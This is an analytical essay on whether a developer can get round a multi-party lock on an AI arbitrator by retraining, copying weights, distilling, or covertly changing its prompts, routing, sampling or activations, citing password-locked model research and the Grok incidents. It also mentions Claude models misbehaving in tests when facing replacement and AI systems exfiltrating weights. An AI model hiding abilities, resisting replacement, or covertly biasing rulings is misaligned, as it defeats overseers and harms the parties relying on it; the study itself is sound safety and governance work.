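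Reinforcement-learning agents were generally harder to complete. Martic and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent with a missing layer plays too badly to produce the good games it would learn from. They tested this with Rainbow, an agent that stores its last million moves and learns from them. Recovery took about 70 per cent as much training as the original when they deleted the stored moves first, but 39 to 52 per cent when they kept the fully trained agent's moves. The shipping arbitrator's log of past cases might help its developer in a similar way, which is a reason to consider locking data as well as weights.

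All these figures are upper bounds. The formula is based on the fastest procedure that exists, but Martic and colleagues tried only two procedures on most models and four on A3C. They thought much faster ones probably exist.

In their tables, AlexNet's hardness at the 90 per cent level was exactly 0.5 no matter which layer was missing. The researchers first reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) after 60,000 batches of photographs in the original training, and after half as many, 30,000, in retraining. The 0.5 probably reflects this timetable more than the missing layer, and reducing the rate sooner in retraining might have produced a lower figure.

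### Scrambled pieces of a language model

AlexNet and the Atari players are very different from an agent that reads contracts. The closest measurement on language models is by Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research, who want strangers to be able to train and run a model together without any of them getting a full copy. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers. But someone could collect all the layers by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names to receive different ones.

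As a defence, the participants keep changing their pieces so that only pieces from the same moment work together. Suppose one participant's piece multiplies its input by 3 and the next one's multiplies by 4, so that together they multiply by 12. The participants then double the first number and halve the second, which gives 6 and 2, and the product is still 12. But someone who took the 3 last week and takes the 2 today gets a product of 6, so the model they put together is wrong.

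In a real model, multiplying by a large random matrix replaces the doubling, and multiplying by its inverse replaces the halving. The participants discard both matrices afterwards. Long and colleagues changed two models in this way 10,000 times, with about half a billion and a billion weights respectively, and the models predicted text as well as before. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds made the model about 3 per cent slower to use.

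They then simulated the theft by combining pieces of the model from different times and training the result until it worked. This took at least 60 per cent as much text as training from scratch. They also define a ratio similar to the hardness formula: the computation needed to produce an equivalent model, divided by the computation needed to produce the original. The ratio includes any computation the thief uses to take part.

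The gap between the 60 per cent and the earlier 40 doesn't show that language models are harder to complete, because the two experiments tested different things. Martic and colleagues erased one part of a model and left the rest intact, whereas Long and colleagues deliberately scrambled the connections between all the pieces. Their figure also depends on the attacks they thought of, and the models were tiny by current standards.

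A bigger problem for override keys is that Long and colleagues assume the whole project needs far more computing power than any participant, including a would-be thief, can supply. That is sensible for a group of volunteers, but an AI developer may well have trained the locked agent by itself. If it did, a hardness of 60 per cent, or even 100 per cent, only means that the developer would have to pay most or all of the training bill again.

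### Locks trained into the weights

Since the cheap ways to train a successor start from an existing model's weights, one might try to make those weights useless as a starting point. Several researchers have trained models to work only when the user supplies a key. This key is a piece of text or a set of numbers. It is unrelated to the threshold schemes described earlier, though the key holders could in principle keep it. If such a lock survived further training, a developer that obtained the arbitrator's weights without the key could neither run the model nor turn it into a successor.

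Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built locks of this kind to find out whether safety testers can uncover an ability that a model is hiding. They trained models with about seven billion weights to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to bring back the good answers without the password.

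On tasks that call for a long written answer, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the performance hidden behind a password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

The lock was harder to break when the attacker had no good examples and could only mark the model's own attempts right or wrong. Training on those marks was still often enough to unlock programming ability, but it failed when the model performed very poorly without the password. In mathematics, the locked model almost never produced a correct answer, so there was little to reward. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, was also less effective than using good examples. It raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below what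 they could do with the password.

A lock may hold better if it is part of the model's original training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on toy models with 18 million weights and found that undoing such a lock took two to four times as many examples as undoing one added later, though the number was still small.

This is a problem for a lock on the arbitrator, because its developer would have plenty of good examples, including any sound ruling on a container dispute. But Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their locks resist fine-tuning, and they say a determined developer might add "self-destructing" models, which are built to thwart it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists several attempts to make fine-tuning for harmful purposes prohibitively expensive, but describes them as too new for anyone to know how robust they are.

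The more recent *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a language model trained to give the right answer if a key comes before the question and a fixed blocking marker if it doesn't. The server also holds a secret, which it uses to derive a new scrambling for each request. The scheme's designers class it as access control rather than cryptographic secrecy, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't control the secret. A developer that owns the server would control the secret unless the secret were kept in an enclave.

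*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claims, for a scheme called ADALOC. The scheme takes the 5 per cent of a network's neurons with the largest weights, sets those weights to zero, and keeps the original values as the key. Without the key, the network's outputs are no better than guesses. The owner can still update the model by changing only the values in the key, so the public part stays the same and remains useless on its own.

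Fine-tuning removed the locks created by three earlier schemes, a problem that ADALOC is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues locked an image classifier with each scheme and then fine-tuned it for a new task, as an owner might do routinely. Afterwards, the classifiers worked without any key, with an accuracy of 76 to 93 per cent. With ADALOC, accuracy without the key stayed at the level of chance, for example 1 per cent on a task with 100 possible answers.

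That comparison slightly overstates ADALOC's protection against a thief, because the owner's updates never touched the public part. In the more relevant test, an attacker had the locked file and up to 20 per cent of the training data, and could fine-tune whatever he liked. His best accuracy was 28.3 per cent on a task where chance is 10 per cent and the key gives 92.6 per cent. On the task with 100 possible answers, he reached 6.1 per cent. If those results hold up, ADALOC protects a model far better than a password would.

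There are good reasons not to count on it for the arbitrator. Wang and colleagues tested classifiers but no models that generate text, and they say the key may be less stable in such models. They leave splitting the key among several parties to future work. Their attacker also had only a fifth of the data, while a developer has all of it.

They also cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a locked network. But a developer doesn't need to recover the original numbers. Martic and colleagues instead trained new ones that worked as well, sometimes for a small fraction of the original cost.

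Even a perfect lock of this kind protects only one file, as an override key does. The image classifiers in the ADALOC experiments began as standard, publicly downloadable networks already trained on ImageNet. An attacker who can't get past the lock can fine-tune the public version instead. Likewise, if an arbitrator was built on an open model, or on an older model the developer still owns, the developer can go back to that model and fine-tune it.

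### Learning from the agent's rulings

Distillation trains a new model on the old one's outputs, so it doesn't require the locked weights. An arbitrator cannot hide its outputs, because the firms have to read its rulings. Even if the parties encrypt every case so that only the enclave and the two firms can see it, the developer could still submit invented cases, unless the terms forbid it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats copying models through their query interface as an established threat and calls for research on how serious it is.

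The quality of the copy depends heavily on the model being trained. For the programming task in the password experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues made their strong model by fine-tuning a code model with seven billion weights on answers from GPT-4. They then trained a general model with one billion weights to imitate the strong one, and its answers remained poor. This isn't a proper test of distillation, because they wanted a poor model and the two models differed in more than size. But it does suggest that a large set of good rulings is of little use to a developer without a capable model to train on them.

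Distillation therefore reduces the cost of a successor mainly for a developer that already has a model close to the one it needs. If a single example can bring out an ability that a model already has, even a few hundred rulings might teach a capable general model the conventions of container arbitration. This is an extrapolation from programming exercises, not a measurement.

Whether the developer needs the rulings also depends on why it is replacing the agent. To pass off the successor as the original, it has to reproduce the original's habits, including its phrasing and its usual awards, and the rulings are the best source for these. A developer that is making the swap because it thinks it has built a better arbitrator can ignore the rulings.

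### A price that falls while the lock stays put

The shipping firms sign for two years. During that time chips become cheaper and training methods improve, so matching a given model costs less and less. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. A successor that costs *c* when the firms sign would cost *c*/3 after one year and *c*/9 after two.

In the earlier example, the developer stands to gain *G* = $50 million from using a successor, against an expected penalty *pL* of $20 million. Training a successor pays as soon as its cost drops below the difference of $30 million. After *t* years this happens if

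c / 3^t < G − pL, or in other words t > log(c / (G − pL)) / log 3

If a successor costs $20 million when the firms sign, it is worth training from the first day. At $60 million, it would be a bad investment at signing but a good one after about seven and a half months. At $90 million, the promise would last a year. For the promise to last the full two years, a successor would have to cost at least $270 million at signing, nine times the $30 million break-even cost at the end. The firms may have checked the costs carefully when they signed and been right that a successor was a bad investment at the time.

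This calculation assumes that the developer can still make the full $50 million late in the term. If the corrupt firm pays $25 million for each year of tilted rulings, only $25 million is left after one year. Subtracting the expected penalty leaves $5 million, which is less than the $30 million the successor still costs, even after its price has fallen from $90 million. Falling prices are therefore most dangerous where one very large case arises near the end of the term, or where the parties keep renewing a lock on an ageing agent.

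The penalty doesn't fall as computing gets cheaper. If the firms could raise the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, the expected penalty would be $50 million, and a developer wouldn't profit even if training a successor were free. Detection is therefore the better investment for a lock that has to last, if anyone knows how to improve it.

Costs could also fall suddenly. Once another firm publishes an open model that is good enough for arbitration, the developer of the locked agent can fine-tune that model instead of training a new one. This could easily cut the cost by more than a factor of nine, and the developer does not control when it happens.

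### Where the cost does protect the promise

Some roles require the most capable models. Open models aren't good enough for these roles, and distillation fails because the student model isn't capable enough. If no rival sells a comparable model, or none will sell to the developer, the developer has to train a new frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes months.

Martic and colleagues similarly say of their own results that even 40 per cent of the training cost may be prohibitive if a model has been in training for months or years.

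The time it takes to train a successor may protect the firms as much as the expense does. If a shipping firm offers a bribe over a case due for a ruling next week, a developer with no successor ready cannot train one in time. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it requires a data centre and many people, some of whom may talk. The parties could try to make such runs harder by restricting the developer's data or computing power.

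This is a fair argument, and it may be decisive for a developer with one product and no other use for a frontier model. It is much weaker for a large AI company, which would pay to train new models for its other customers even if it had never promised anything to two shipping firms. For that company, the cost of breaking the promise is the cost of adapting a new model to arbitration, not the cost of the whole training run.

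If that adaptation costs $1 million, the successor's figure in the earlier table falls from 40 to 21, the same as the kept copy's. Seeing the training run wouldn't help the firms either, because everybody expects the company to be training something. They would learn only that a new model exists, which the company will probably have announced itself.

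## Can anyone prove that no copy of the weights was kept?

A developer that kept a copy of the arbitrator from before the lock can alter it slightly and send it the cases, instead of training a successor. The copy has the original's phrasing and makes the usual awards, so the shipping firms would have trouble noticing the swap. Before they sign, they would like proof that no usable weights exist outside the lock, but nobody can prove this once the developer has held the weights in readable form. The best remedy is to train the model so that no readable copy ever exists, which requires chips that nobody sells yet.

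### Copies made before the lock

By the time a model is finished and ready to lock, the developer already has many copies of its weights. During training, the chips hold the weights in memory, and the training program regularly saves them to disk as a checkpoint so a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model. Engineers then copy the finished file to the machines that test it, to backup storage and to every server that answers users. These copies are normal, and it would be careless not to make backups.

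Suppose the developer finishes the arbitrator on Monday and the five key holders meet on Friday. They generate a key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it, and an enclave uses it to encrypt the weights. This creates an encrypted copy but doesn't delete the original file. The holders can be certain that nobody has the whole key and still not know whether an unencrypted copy of the weights exists.

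Storing that file would take a few terabytes of cloud storage, which cost perhaps a few hundred dollars a year, so nearly all of the $1 million assumed earlier for the kept copy would go toward altering and running it.

### Proving that a file is still there

Cryptographers have good methods for proving the opposite, that a copy was kept. A proof of retrievability shows that someone still holds a file without requiring them to send it. A 2026 proposal would use such proofs for retired AI models, under the name "proof of retention". The company would register a fingerprint of the weights when it archives them, then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the matching file.

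One common design uses only simple arithmetic. Suppose the file has three blocks with values 4, 9 and 2, and all sums are modulo 17, as in the key-splitting example.

1. Before the company archives the file, a checker picks a secret multiplier, say 3, and a secret number for each block, say 5, 1 and 6. Each block gets a tag, which is its secret number plus 3 times the block. The tags are 0, 11 and 12, and the company stores them with the file.
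2. Months later, the checker picks some blocks at random and a random factor for each, say 2 for the first block and 1 for the third.
3. The company combines those blocks, 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and their tags in the same way, 2 × 0 + 1 × 12 = 12. It sends back only the 10 and the 12.
4. The checker combines the secret numbers, 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16, and adds 3 × 10. The total is 46, which leaves remainder 12 and matches.

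A company that had lost the third block would have to guess, and with numbers of realistic size it would almost never guess right. The answer is equally short for a file of any size, and the checker doesn't need to ask about every block. If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, a random sample of 460 will include at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time.

The company could register a file full of zeros and keep that, so an auditor has to confirm at the start that the file is the real model. The shipping firms would then know that the company hasn't destroyed their arbitrator, but not whether it has a second copy, because it would send the same 10 and 12 however many copies it had.

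A cleverer test would not help, because a dishonest developer can pass any test that an honest one can pass after deleting all its spare copies. The dishonest developer puts one copy on a disk beforehand, unplugs the disk, and then does exactly what the honest one would do, so all its answers are the same. This argument fails only if the developer has nowhere to put the extra copy or if the data cannot be copied. Researchers have found uses for both exceptions.

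### Proving that a device is empty

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) deals with small devices, such as sensors, whose storage is limited and known in advance. To make sure that no old data or malicious code remains on the device, a verifier takes four steps.

1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device's writable memory can hold.
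2. The device writes them over everything in that memory and sends them back.
3. The verifier sends the new program.
4. The device confirms that it has arrived, with a checksum if the connection is unreliable.

Random bits cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of them has no room left for anything else. The proof works however much computing power the attacker has. But it assumes that nobody has added memory to the device, and that the device communicates only with the verifier during the exchange. Otherwise it could pass the random bits to a helper and keep its old contents. (Later versions of the protocol time the replies, so that a distant helper would be too slow.)

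These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor but unrealistic for an AI developer. The two shipping firms could have one of the developer's servers filled with random data, and they might then be sure that this server held nothing else, but the weights would still fit on a few disks that anyone can buy. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* describes the verifier as a powerful computer and the device as one with limited resources. Here the firms are the verifiers, and they have far fewer resources than the data centre they are checking. Proofs of retrievability are designed for that situation.

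### Data that cannot be copied

The other exception comes from quantum physics. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) begins with an example in which Alice locks a message in a safe and gives it to Bob, who doesn't have the key. If Bob returns the safe unopened, Alice knows that he will never read the message, even if he later gets the key. If Alice uses an encrypted file instead, Bob can copy it before returning it, so Alice learns nothing from getting it back. Broadbent and Islam conclude that certified deletion is impossible with ordinary information.

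Quantum states, however, cannot in general be copied. In their scheme, Alice sends Bob a series of quantum bits, each encoded in one of two ways. Reading a bit the wrong way gives a random result and destroys what it contained. The bits with the first encoding protect the message, and those with the second are traps, but Bob doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, he reads every bit the second way and sends Alice the results. She checks the traps, which he can get right only by reading them the second way. Because he can't tell the traps from the other bits, he has to read them all that way, which destroys what the others contained.

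If Bob tried to keep the message by reading every bit in the first way, he would have to guess the traps. With 20 traps, he would guess them all correctly about once in a million attempts. Broadbent and Islam also prove security against more sophisticated cheating, and they say current quantum technology is good enough for the scheme. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message for Bob, but the extended version still needs quantum states.

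This doesn't help the shipping firms, even with better quantum computers, because a language model's weights are ordinary numbers on ordinary disks. The scheme also certifies only that Bob, who never opened the safe, can no longer open it. The developer is in Alice's position because it made the weights, and Alice knows the message whatever happens to the safe.

### Secrets that nobody ever holds

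Making sure that nobody ever has a secret is easier than proving that somebody has deleted it. Some cryptographic systems depend on public numbers computed from a secret, and anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs. To prevent this, their designers hold a set-up ceremony. Each participant in turn picks a random factor, works it into the public numbers without revealing it, and then destroys the factor. The secret is the product of all the factors, and nobody ever calculates it.

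Suppose three participants, again working modulo 17, each pick a factor, and the first two pick 3 and 5 and then conspire. They know their factors multiply to 15, but the third could have picked anything from 1 to 16, and each choice gives a different secret. So a single participant who really destroys his factor is enough to protect everyone. Six people took part in such a ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2016.

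A single person who keeps a copy of the weights defeats a claim of exclusive custody, whereas the ceremony fails only if every participant cheats. If six participants each have an independent, even chance of cheating, they all cheat in only one of 64 ceremonies on average. If 50 engineers have had access to the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having kept a copy, the chance that at least one copy exists is about 39 per cent. This estimate assumes that the engineers act on their own, but the firms are mainly worried about what the developer might tell the engineers to do.

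For a model, the equivalent of a ceremony would be training by several parties, none of whom ever sees all the weights. Secure multi-party computation could do this in principle, but it is far too slow. The shifting pieces that Long and colleagues tested come closer, if the developer is only one of many participants.

### Encrypting the weights from the first training step

Special chips could achieve something similar while the developer trains the model alone. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which controls everything that goes in or out. The second processor can encrypt the weights before they leave. The developer can then save as many checkpoints and backups as it likes, but only other chips of this kind can use them. If someone tries to open the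 enclosure, it erases its secrets and permanently disables the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this model locking. Researchers can train and test the model, but to use it elsewhere they need a decryption key from an oversight body or from several parties acting together. The five key holders in the shipping case would have to generate their key before training starts, not after it ends.

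Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that model locking doesn't prevent misuse by the original developer. They are concerned with theft and premature release, and a laboratory that trained a model on locked chips could still run it on those chips. The shipping firms, however, need to guard against the original developer. The chips would therefore also have to block any use or fine-tuning of the weights that three holders haven't approved. This seems possible, since Petrie and colleagues envisage rules about what other chips may do with encrypted weights, but the hardware would have to do more than encrypt them.

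That hardware doesn't exist yet. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but uncertain how secure it could be, and the prototype they described was not meant to meet all their security requirements. Al Ramiah and colleagues put model locking one to five years away, an estimate they took from earlier work on verifying AI treaties. In the same field, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that most of its estimates deserve little confidence and assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11. It also says that weights only certain chips can decrypt would probably not be safe from someone who physically extracts a chip's key, unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially.

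*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading chip designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so a government that wants all frontier training to take place on chips with the mechanism would have to wait 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. A developer that volunteers needs only enough of these chips for its own model, so it could start as soon as the first ones are on sale. Adding the second processor to existing chips would be quicker still, though an attacker might find that processor easier to disconnect.

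The firms would also have to trust whoever controls the second processor's software. Petrie and colleagues want k out of n authorised parties to sign every update, and those parties could presumably approve one that switches the encryption off. They might be governments or regulators with no interest in container disputes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could stop working unless it receives an update every three months or so. The signers could then disable the arbitrator by not signing updates.

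The encryption has to begin with the training of the model underlying the arbitrator, because a developer that still has a readable version of that model can fine-tune it again. Even then, the developer could run the same training program on the same data a second time, on ordinary chips, and get a very similar model, but it would have to pay for the whole training run twice.

Until the chips exist, the developer could keep the weights in one or a few data centres that outsiders monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as the most promising way to know where a model is running, if the security also holds against the developer's own staff. It also lists whistleblower protection and employee interviews among the measures that could be ready within a year. These measures cannot prove that no copy exists, but people have to make and run a copy,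 and any of them may disclose it. In the earlier example, keeping a copy stops being profitable once the chance of detection rises from 20 per cent to just over 49 per cent.

### A promise to keep the weights

Some developers have good reasons to keep copies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users are attached to particular models, that researchers want to study old ones, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, it added that being retired might matter to the models themselves.

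Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. A preserved copy can therefore also be a working copy, which is what worries someone relying on an override key. A company that has pledged to preserve an agent's weights cannot also claim that it has no copy outside the lock.

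The developer could keep both promises by preserving the weights only in encrypted form, under the key that the holders share. Any number of encrypted backups would be harmless, and a proof of retrievability works on an encrypted file as well as on a readable one. But the model could be run again only if enough holders kept their shares. If three of the five lost theirs, the developer could still prove every month that it had the file, but nobody could ever run the model again. For a two-year lock, the terms could provide for the developer to receive the key at the end.

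Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks that Anthropic should not have pledged to preserve its models' weights. If a deployed model turned out to be extremely dangerous, for instance by helping someone build biological weapons, keeping its weights might be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. This is a strong argument for being able to delete a model. But if Anthropic did delete one, the public would have to take its word that no copy was left.

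## Can the agent be changed without touching its weights?

A developer doesn't need a copy or a successor if it can change the arbitrator's rulings while the approved weights stay in the enclave. It can try to do this through the scaffold, by far the cheapest route in the earlier cost table. How far it gets depends on how much of the scaffold the key holders put inside the enclave rather than leaving on the developer's other machines.

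### The parts around the weights

The model reads its standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every case. Adding one sentence, such as "Presume poor packing when the cause of water damage is unclear," could move money from one shipping firm to the other in hundreds of cases.

Memory and retrieved documents determine what information the agent has about a case. A developer could leave out past rulings that help one side, or let the agent forget things. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally caused Claude Code, its programming agent, to forget its earlier reasoning. The software was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's break, but it kept doing so at every later turn. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the agent kept working but lost track of the reasons for its earlier choices. An arbitrator with this fault might finish reading the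 second firm's file but no longer have its reasons for believing the first.

An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can find out and do. For example, an arbitrator that can't look up weather records has to rely on what the firms submit to judge whether there was a storm.

Filters block or divert what goes into the model or comes out of it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched one model as two products, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected users such as security specialists. With its filters set to block cyberattack requests, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of cyberattack skills. Mythos 5 has the same weights without those filters, and Anthropic says it is the strongest model in the world at cyberattack tasks.

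Routing can send a request to a different model. When a Fable filter catches a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 normally replies instead, and Anthropic tells the user. OpenAI's routing in ChatGPT is less visible. In September 2025 the company began testing a system that sends individual messages on sensitive topics to another model. ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks, according to a statement by OpenAI's head of ChatGPT that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced.

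At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software picks one according to its sampling settings. Suppose that in a close case the arbitrator finds for the first firm 45 per cent of the time. A developer that runs the case four times and keeps the ruling it likes has a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one for that firm. Software faults can also affect which tokens are picked. InfoQ (2025), summarising Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), reports that a compiler bug did this to one Claude model for almost two weeks.

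Finally, the developer can adjust the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading and writing. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) gives the usual method, known as steering:

h′ = h + λd

Here h is a list of activations, d is a direction and λ sets how much of d is added to h. The direction d is the average of the activations when the model shows some behaviour minus their average when it doesn't. If those averages are (4, 1) and (2, 2), then d = (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, activations of (3, 3) become (4, 2.5). A real model has thousands of activations in each layer.

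Steering can work about as well as fine-tuning for some purposes. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites experiments in which steering raised or lowered models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, without harming their general knowledge. But *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) notes that the field has not settled how to judge whether such methods are reliable in practical use. It is therefore an open question whether anyone could steer an arbitrator towards one shipping firm.

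A signature over the weights would reveal none of these changes, because it depends only on the weights file. If the developer routes a case elsewhere, the signature remains valid even though the signed model didn't decide the case. Remote attestation can also cover the instructions, the sampling settings and the calculation itself. If the holders wrote these into the enclave's program, the developer can't alter them without changing the program's digest. But the developer can still change anything the program reads from outside, such as a settings file or a collection of past rulings.

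### Grok in May and July 2025

The best-known examples of such changes come from Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to posts on X. Elon Musk owns both companies. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions. Grok then began answering questions about baseball and television with remarks on an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours.

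xAI explained itself nearly two days after the change. It said that someone had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had got around its review process for prompts. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. In February it had blamed another employee for telling Grok, without asking anyone, to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

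The July incident was worse. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". But xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said it had updated code "upstream" of Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought back a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account on X on the evening of 8 July, though KEYT reported that people could still use the chatbot privately.

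xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running Grok with parts of the instructions removed, and they settled on three passages. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused.

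By then xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, as it had promised in May. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the passage about political correctness, as xAI quoted it, appeared nowhere in the history of those prompts. Anyone who read the published prompts during those 16 hours would have seen different instructions from the ones Grok was following. A shipping firm that gets its copy of the arbitrator's instructions from the developer could likewise be reading different instructions from the ones the arbitrator follows.

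These incidents don't prove that the weights stayed the same, because outsiders have to rely on xAI's own account of what it changed. According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that the problem was in the foundation model. Czopek also thought that Grok's training probably played a part.

A test by the *New York Times* comes closer to isolating the effect of the instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the 11 July prompts, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. According to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A business version, which runs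 without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

So a few lines of text can, within hours, change how an agent answers, though not always in the direction its developer wants. The changes to Grok were crude enough for the public to notice at once. A developer that wanted to favour one shipping firm would need a smaller, more precise change, and it could test versions privately on old case files until it found one that worked. We therefore can't infer much from the Grok incidents about how likely such a change is to be detected.

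The faults in Claude Code may be a better comparison. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026 but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It took over a week to trace the memory bug, which had passed several code reviews and automated tests. If a developer with full access to its own system and a stream of complaints needs that long, two firms that see only their own rulings might never notice a small bias.

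### The same model with two harnesses

The surroundings can also make a large difference to what an agent is able to do. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Testers call the scaffold around a model a harness, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two of them. The best scores were 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other. They came from different settings for how long the model reasons, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer:

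| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what Astra retains from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the context window. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

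OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are only indirect evidence about a broken promise. They measure how well a model reaches the fixed goals of puzzle games, while the shipping firms are worried that the developer will change the arbitrator's goal. An arbitrator could keep its score on any test of legal reasoning and still favour one firm whenever the evidence is close, or lose 30 points and remain impartial. But the results do show that identical weights don't guarantee identical performance, so a firm that tested the arbitrator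 before signing knows only how it behaves in the scaffold used for the test.

### Leaving the agent alone

The developer can also keep every part of the arbitrator as it was and stop asking it for rulings, which needs no signatures.

OpenAI did something like this openly in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Ordinary ChatGPT users lost access to it, and many were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that the company would bring GPT-4o back and that ChatGPT would begin to display which model was answering.

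OpenAI reversed its decision because many people noticed they had lost something they liked. The shipping firms couldn't count on a similar response, especially if the developer diverted only a few cases. Suppose the arbitrator hears 400 cases in two years and four of them account for most of the money. The developer could send those four to a different model and the other 396 to the locked agent. It could also let the locked agent rule on all 400 and replace four of the rulings before they reach the firms.

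The terms therefore need to require consulting the agent as well as ban altering it. They could make a ruling binding on the firms only if the enclave has signed it, though the firms would still need a way to check that signature.

### A key over the whole system

The holders could try to close these gaps by requiring three signatures for any change to the scaffold. For the arbitrator, the lock would have to cover roughly the following:

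| Part | What the lock would fix | An honest reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The exact text | A sentence has an effect nobody intended |
| Memory and documents | What the agent retains and which sources it consults | A shipping convention changes |
| Tools and permissions | The list of tools and what each may do | An outside service changes its interface |
| Filters | Their rules and, if they are AI models, their weights | Someone finds a way past them |
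| Routing | Which model hears each case | A server fails |
| Sampling settings | The values, and one attempt per ruling | The software has a bug |
| Activations | The program that runs the model | A new safety measure relies on steering |

Even this lock can't cover everything the agent reads, because an arbitrator has to read new documents. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot, searched the web when asked for its surname and could return the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that it also looked up Musk's views when asked for its own. The holders can't approve in advance what a source will contain, even if they approve the list of sources.

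xAI changed Grok's instructions as a stopgap, while The Decoder reported that a fix to the model itself was in the works. Developers often rely on the scaffold in this way because it is much quicker to change than the weights. A lock on the whole system would take away the quick remedy along with the slow one.

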